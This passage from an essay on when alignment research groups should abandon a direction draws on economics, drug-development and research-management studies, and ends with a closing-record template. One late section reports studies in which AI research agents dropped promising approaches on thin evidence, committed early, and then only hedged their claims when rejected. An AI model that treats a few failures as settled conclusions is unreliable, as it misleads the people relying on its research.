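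Some of Benkert and Letina's assumptions suit alignment, where approaches differ greatly in cost and nobody can list them all. But their result depends on the assumption that one approach's failure makes the others more promising, which often looks wrong. Many ELK proposals failed for the same reason, and so did many defences against adversarial examples. In Wu's model, too, failures make the whole problem look harder. More than one approach might also work, and an alignment experiment rarely rules an approach out for good.

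Their result also holds only if a group can do an arbitrarily small amount of research. Suppose the smallest useful team needs two researcher-years per round. In the example above, the fourth round would be worth only 1.9, so the search would end after the third. I would therefore use a finite stopping rule for most of the people working on an alignment direction, and keep a small effort going only if someone can name an untried approach that the earlier failures make more likely to work.

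### The effect of a deadline

A deadline lowers the value of success if people need time to use the solution. Suppose a solution is worth 500 with plenty of time left but only 250 if it arrives in the last year. The stopping chance in that year doubles to 20 percent, and the invented direction fell below that level at 69 researcher-years. So a group that could have continued for another ten researcher-years without a deadline should stop immediately, provided its members have something else useful to do.

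New approaches lose value even faster, because someone has to find, develop and then use them. Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, study a person who can either work on an initial idea that may be fundamentally flawed or look for an alternative that would need further work. Their main example is an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone before the money runs out.

If the first idea looks good and the deadline is distant, the best plan is to start with that idea, leave it after a period of failure, and look for an alternative. If none turns up in time, the researcher should return to the first idea. It is no more likely to be sound than when the researcher left it, but it could still succeed at any moment, whereas a new idea would arrive too late to develop. Gittins's rule no longer applies, because the value of looking for an alternative falls as the deadline approaches,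 even while nobody is looking.

This return to the first idea depends on the deadline, the extra work that an alternative needs, and the cost of effort. If any one of these is missing, the person should switch at most once. The hypothetical group might face the same choice with ten people and one year left. Another year on the old direction would have about a 2 percent chance of success, which is barely worth the effort but still better than starting on an approach that needs three years.

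Carnehl and Schneider also find that more confidence in the first idea can lower the chance of success, because people start looking for alternatives too late. A tighter deadline can correct this by making them look earlier. The lesson for alignment is to look for alternatives while there is still time to develop them. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, it may already be too late to look for approaches that only people can develop.

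Rahmani and Ramachandran (2021), who study projects done for clients, note that teams may respond to an approaching deadline by working harder or by widening their search. For a research direction near its limit, working harder mostly uses up the remaining researcher-years sooner. That helps if the direction is sound, but the stopping point should still depend on effective effort rather than the date.

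### Learning from other groups' failures

Groups working on the same direction should count their failures together. Suppose two groups have each put 55 effective researcher-years into the invented direction without duplicating each other's work. A group that knew only about its own failures would put the chance that the direction is workable at 25 percent. Together they have put in 110 years, so the chance is 10 percent and both should stop. If neither knows about the other, they might continue until they have put in 220 years between them, when the chance is about 1 percent.

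If a research group would certainly announce a success, others can treat its silence as failure, as long as they know how much effort it has spent. A secretive group could publish that number without revealing its methods. Publishing which approaches it tried would help even more, because others could then work out how much of the effort overlapped.

When groups use different approaches, how much one group's failure should lower another's confidence depends on how the approaches are related. Suppose approaches A and B each have an even chance of being valid, and there is an even chance that they share an assumption that makes them either both valid or both flawed. If A fails for 110 researcher-years, the chance that B is valid falls from 50 to 30 percent. The group working on B should then plan for about 67 researcher-years of work instead of 110.

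The opposite happens if only one of the approaches can be right. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) considers two projects, A and B, of which exactly one can succeed. If A fails for 50 researcher-years at the usual success rate, its chance falls from 50 to 27 percent, and B's rises to 73 percent. One of the two always has at least an even chance, so with the numbers used here it would never be right to abandon both. That conclusion requires certainty that one of them works, which nobody can have about two alignment proposals.

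Sharing results can also tempt each group to wait for the others. If two groups pay their own costs but each counts only half the value of a solution, both will want to stop when the chance falls to 20 percent, after a combined 69 researcher-years instead of 110. A funder that cares about the full value could pay one group to do the remaining 41 researcher-years and require it to publish what failed.

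## Keeping to the rule: how research managers stop projects

A group that has set a limit of 110 researcher-years can still persuade itself to exceed it. When it reaches the limit, the people applying the rule have usually worked on the direction for years, and they nearly always have a promising experiment half finished. Research managers in industry and government often face the same problem, and some of their practices would work in alignment.

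### Agreeing in advance what would end the work

Taylor (2016), in *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects*, describes how the drug company Novartis manages projects. Before a project starts, the team should agree on a "go/no go" experiment that would end the project if it failed. One team admitted in its proposal that competitors were ahead and explained how news of their progress would affect its own decisions. The company closed that project early, once the competitors were clearly too far ahead to catch.

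Without such an agreement, the question of stopping may never come up. Meservy and Niederman (2011) argue in *Pulling the Plug* that researchers tend to reconsider a project only when they get disturbing news. They asked 58 information-systems researchers about abandoned projects, and 21 took part. In some cases, sponsors had backed out or companies had changed the terms for collecting data. One team spent over a year analyzing earlier studies, found nothing compelling and got busy with other things, and a member of the team was unsure whether they had abandoned the paper. An alignment group with steady funding and no sponsor to lose could drift like this for much longer, so it should schedule a review in advance.

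The group should also decide in advance which results will count. A hopeless direction had a 20 percent chance of passing the earlier milestone by luck. If the group holds five reviews, each with a new test of that kind, and grants an extension for any single pass, a hopeless direction has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one. Yet one pass and four failures together should cut the odds that the direction is workable to 1/64 of what they were.

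Drug developers have an advantage here because some of their tests have fairly clear results. Taylor describes a team that ended a project after an inhaled drug caused lung inflammation in preclinical tests. Few alignment problems have tests with such clear results, so a group may also need an outsider to judge whether it has reached a milestone.

### Giving the decision to someone without a stake

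In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive splitting research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others read that a predecessor had chosen. They all then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, the students who had picked it gave it about $13 million, and the others gave it about $9 million.

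Some of that gap may reflect honest belief, since students presumably picked the division they thought had better prospects. But having to persuade a newcomer of those prospects is a useful test.

Taylor recommends bringing in people from outside the project. One Novartis programme had members of several related projects review all their compounds as if they were one large team, so that nobody was defending only their own. She also tells teams to report results plainly and not try to "sell" the project.

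At the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy research for the US government, programme directors have the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fall short, and the agency's director decides (National Academies, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017). Programme directors aren't neutral, because they also recommended the projects for funding. But they serve renewable three-year terms, so a successor may inherit a project without having backed it.

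This is harder to copy in alignment, where the few people who understand a direction are often those working on it, their friends or their rivals for the same grants. A funder could ask two outsiders from neighbouring directions, one hopeful and one sceptical, to read the direction's record and each write down a probability of success before they talk to each other. If the group then overrules them, it should explain why in writing.

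### Closing, shrinking or pausing

ARPA-E's managers can cut or expand a project as well as abandon it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. They found that managers changed projects often, especially the timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

ARPA-E rarely terminated projects outright. Around 2014, its acting director said it had ended 18 of the 362 projects it had funded, or 5 percent, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. That share is surprisingly low. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* notes that the agency's managers can quickly end a stalled project and that its failure rate should be higher than that of ordinary energy programmes. But many of the 362 projects were still running, and the 18 exclude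 any projects that managers shrank or that reached the end of their grants. The agency has since funded over 1,700 projects, so the early rate may not describe its later practice.

Drug developers stop projects at much higher rates. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, reported in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that 29 percent of drug programmes in the second phase of human trials went on to the third. About 8 percent of those that entered the first phase won approval. Each phase ends with results and a request for much more money, so a company has to decide again whether to continue, while a research grant that is routinely renewed every year doesn't require that decision.

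Stricter decisions about which projects to stop may raise the success rate of those that continue. *Impact of a Five-Dimensional Framework on R&D Productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018), by Morgan, Brown and colleagues, describes how the company began judging its drug projects against five fixed questions, including whether the target was right and the drug was safe. The share of candidate drugs that got through the third phase of trials rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. The company also changed its research in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the questions.

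These organisations also get signals from outside, such as private investment. Companies that grew out of ARPA-E projects have raised $15.2 billion from private investors, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Nobody sells a solution to ELK, so a funder that backs a hopeless approach to it won't lose customers. Alignment funders therefore have to rely more on deliberate reviews.

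When the hypothetical group reaches its limit, it could reasonably shrink if a small team could still run a specific, informative test. Under the numbers behind the 110-year limit, keeping all ten people for another three years would lose about seven researcher-years of expected value, while keeping two would lose about 0.3. Pausing makes more sense if the group can name what is missing and has a condition for resuming. The group should close the direction if the known obstacle would also stop every other approach it can think of.

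Shrinking a project can also harm it. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The managers may have cut projects that were already weak, but a cut can also leave people without time to finish an experiment they have started. A group that shrinks should plan a smaller project for the people who remain.

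### Whether people really stop too late

The usual argument for strict rules is that they counter the *sunk-cost effect*, a tendency to keep investing in something because one has already invested a lot. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company whose rival had just launched a better plane. When the company had already spent $9 million of the $10 million budgeted for its own plane, 41 of 48 people said they would spend the last $1 million to finish it. When it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 said they would put $1 million into the same idea.

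A plane that is nearly finished may seem more certain to work, which could explain part of that difference. Their theatre experiment avoids this problem because all the season-ticket buyers were offered the same plays, and a randomly chosen group got an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, and people with a discount went to about 3.3. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half.

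Firms also seem to stop too late, especially when they have nothing else to work on. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Young firms that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase to the second. Their drugs did worse in the second phase, and fewer won approval. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to give it up.

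Many alignment groups are in the same position, because a five-person organisation with one agenda may have to close if it drops that agenda. Cash reserves don't necessarily help. They made it easier for MIRI to announce its failure, but among the young drug firms the pattern was stronger in those with more cash. A funder could reduce the pressure by promising staff a year's salary while they look for a new direction, provided they end the old one on time.

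Other experiments give less reason to worry about sunk costs. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure on an island or paid to move to another. If sunk costs mattered to them, people who had paid more to reach an island should have stayed longer, but the effect was small and inconsistent.

Chip Heath found the opposite error in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995). People often set a mental budget for a project and stopped when they had used it up, even if the next payment would have been worthwhile. A limit of 110 researcher-years could encourage this mistake, which is another reason to write the extension for reaching a milestone into the rule from the start.

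### What the internet standards study says about quitting

Although the study of internet standards estimated that half of the abandoned proposals were good, Timothy Simcoe, who worked on it, warns more against persisting too long than against giving up too early. In Boston University's *When to admit failure*, he says that optimism can do great harm in research, and advises people to "behave as though time is scarce" and not as though ideas are. More experienced developers quit sooner and so spent less time on projects that didn't work out.

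Both readings can be right, because dropping a good proposal does little harm if another is easy to find. Good new directions are scarcer in alignment, so experienced researchers there should probably be slower to quit than Simcoe suggests.

The benefits of alignment research also go mostly to people who don't pay for it. In the published version of the study, Ganglmair and colleagues simulated a research subsidy and a prize for publication. The subsidy increased output more, but the best policy depended on how much the research helped others. A researcher who counts only the personal benefit may quit sooner than is best for everyone else, like the two groups that each counted half the value of a solution.

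### Penalising failure and celebrating it

A strict stopping rule can discourage exploration if people fear what will happen to them when it applies. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can use a familiar method or explore a new one. It finds that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate, or even reward, early failure and to reward later success.

Suppose a familiar line of research produces a useful result in 60 percent of years. A new method has a 20 percent chance of being sound, in which case it produces a result every year. If it isn't sound, the researcher finds out after one fruitless year and returns to the familiar line. Over ten years, starting with the new method yields 6.3 results on average, compared with 6 for the familiar line, so a funder should prefer the new method.

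Suppose the funder dismisses anyone with no result in the first year. The researcher can then expect 3.8 results from the familiar line and only 2 from the new method, so a sensible researcher will stay with the familiar line. If the funder instead ignores the first year and rewards only later results, the new method is better again, with 6.1 expected results compared with 5.4.

Ederer and Manso tested a similar idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) by having people run a simulated lemonade stand. Participants whose pay depended only on later results explored more and were more likely to find the best strategy. The threat of early termination weakened this effect, and a guaranteed payment on leaving restored some of it.

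Evidence from real laboratories supports the same conclusion. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and winds down its support gradually, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists wrote highly cited papers at a much higher rate, but they also produced more flops. Their funding was also more flexible, so tolerance for failure may not be the only cause.

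A funder can therefore be strict about a research direction while treating the researchers working on it generously. In Taylor's example, an Alzheimer's team held back its leading compound in favour of a better one, and the company treated this as a good decision. Bob and Carol, the imaginary researchers who drifted into easier work, might have stayed with a hard problem if an honest failure had been good for their careers.

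The opposite worry is that praise for quitting can go too far. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* is an anonymous post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. It responded to the popularity of a post announcing the closure of a charity that had worked on foreign-aid policy, where results can take years. It argues that a project with a 20 percent chance of success may be well worth continuing if success would be transformative, and that such projects usually look like failures early on.

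One commenter argued that charities from the incubator AIM still run too long. The commenter expected far more impact overall if AIM started six charities, closed the weakest two after two years, and moved their staff and money to the best two. That would close about 33 percent of charities, roughly double the current rate. The post's author answered that people who leave a failed charity mostly compete for jobs that attract talented applicants anyway, so moving them may achieve less than moving the money. A founder might then be right to look for other funding even when the original funder is right to withdraw.

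The reply's proposal depends on identifying the two weakest projects after two years. That may be realistic for charities with measurable results, but six alignment directions might all have nothing to show by then, and the choice of which two to close would be nearly random. It would be better to close those that missed a milestone they should have reached if they were sound.

### AI agents make both mistakes

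AI agents can be bad at deciding when to stop, even though they have no salary or reputation to protect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the research question from one of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors reviewed both results and rejected them.

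One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other considered six ways to detect when the data a model receives have changed, and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left before its original deadline, it committed to a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. A reviewer called this "a huge leap".

After that, neither agent changed course. When their AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Either could have started again with a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed approach, but neither did. So after giving up their best ideas too early, the agents spent too long on the ones that remained.

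The researchers had set a 48-hour minimum for exploration to prevent early commitment, but it didn't solve the problem. A second agent could waive the minimum by judging the exploration sufficient. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to persist. A partial repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, though two research questions are a small sample.

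*SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a challenge from outside can help. One person worked with two AI agents on hard mathematical search problems. A worker agent ran experiments, and an ideator agent with a separate conversation history suggested directions. The worker repeatedly treated a few small failures as a reason to drop a whole family of approaches. The human and the ideator asked it to separate the versions it had tested from its general conclusion.

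One problem was to find a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies several equations exactly. The worker recommended stopping a line of research on it after a few early comparisons, but continued after further exchanges. That research led to a program that solved 18 of 33 benchmark cases that nobody had reported solving without specialised graphics processors.

Some quick rejections were right. For example, the ideator proposed a new way to generate hard test problems, but a standard solver finished them in under seven seconds, so the worker dropped the idea. The project had only one human researcher and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the challenges contributed. But it suggests a rule for groups that use agents. Before an agent closes a direction, it must list exactly what it tested, and someone else must decide whether the list supports the conclusion.

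### What a closing record should contain

The same project shows why abandoned work is worth keeping. Early on, the worker built a generator of hard test problems, then moved on to other ideas but left the generator's code and measurements in the shared files. When the human later asked which generator had the strongest evidence behind it, the worker compared the stored results and went back to the old one, which became the basis of the final set of problems. If the files had contained only the note "tried, didn't work", the worker would probably have had to start again.

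The records also have to include how people ran the tests. At one point, 24 test runs were sharing 16 processor cores, which made the results unreliable, and the team had to repeat the runs. A later reader who saw only the results might have mistaken a shortage of computing power for a property of the problem.

If the invented group closes its direction at 110 effective researcher-years, its record might look like this:

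| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the group is giving up | Its ten approaches, but not the problem |
| Effort | 110 effective researcher-years, plausibly 70 to 145, out of about 250 nominal |
| Where the effort went | 90 years on eight approaches that needed a person to recognise a correct answer, and 10 on each of two that didn't |
| Tests | Each milestone, its passing score, the score reached and the simpler method it had to beat |
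| Best explanation | People couldn't tell sound proposals from flawed ones. This accounts for eight failures, but not the other two |
| Reason for stopping | The chance that the direction is workable fell to 10 percent. Nobody showed that the problem is impossible |
| Left untried | Any long attempt that doesn't depend on human judgment |
| Materials | Code, raw results, failed runs, computing conditions and a person to contact |
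| When to look again | The agreed test of AI models as reviewers, and who will run it |

The group should write this record while its members are still employed, since people forget details quickly and former colleagues have little reason to help. The record should also include any reasons for stopping that were unrelated to the evidence, such as a grant running out or an important member leaving. If some of the methods are too dangerous to publish, the group can share that part privately with people who need it.

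The entry on where the effort went matters most to anyone with a new idea. Suppose a newcomer has an approach that doesn't rely on human judgment. If the record gave only the total, the newcomer might count all 110 researcher-years against the approach and lower its estimated chance of success from 50 percent to 10. Only 20 of those years went into approaches of that kind, and counting just those, with the same success rate, would lower the estimate to about 40 percent.
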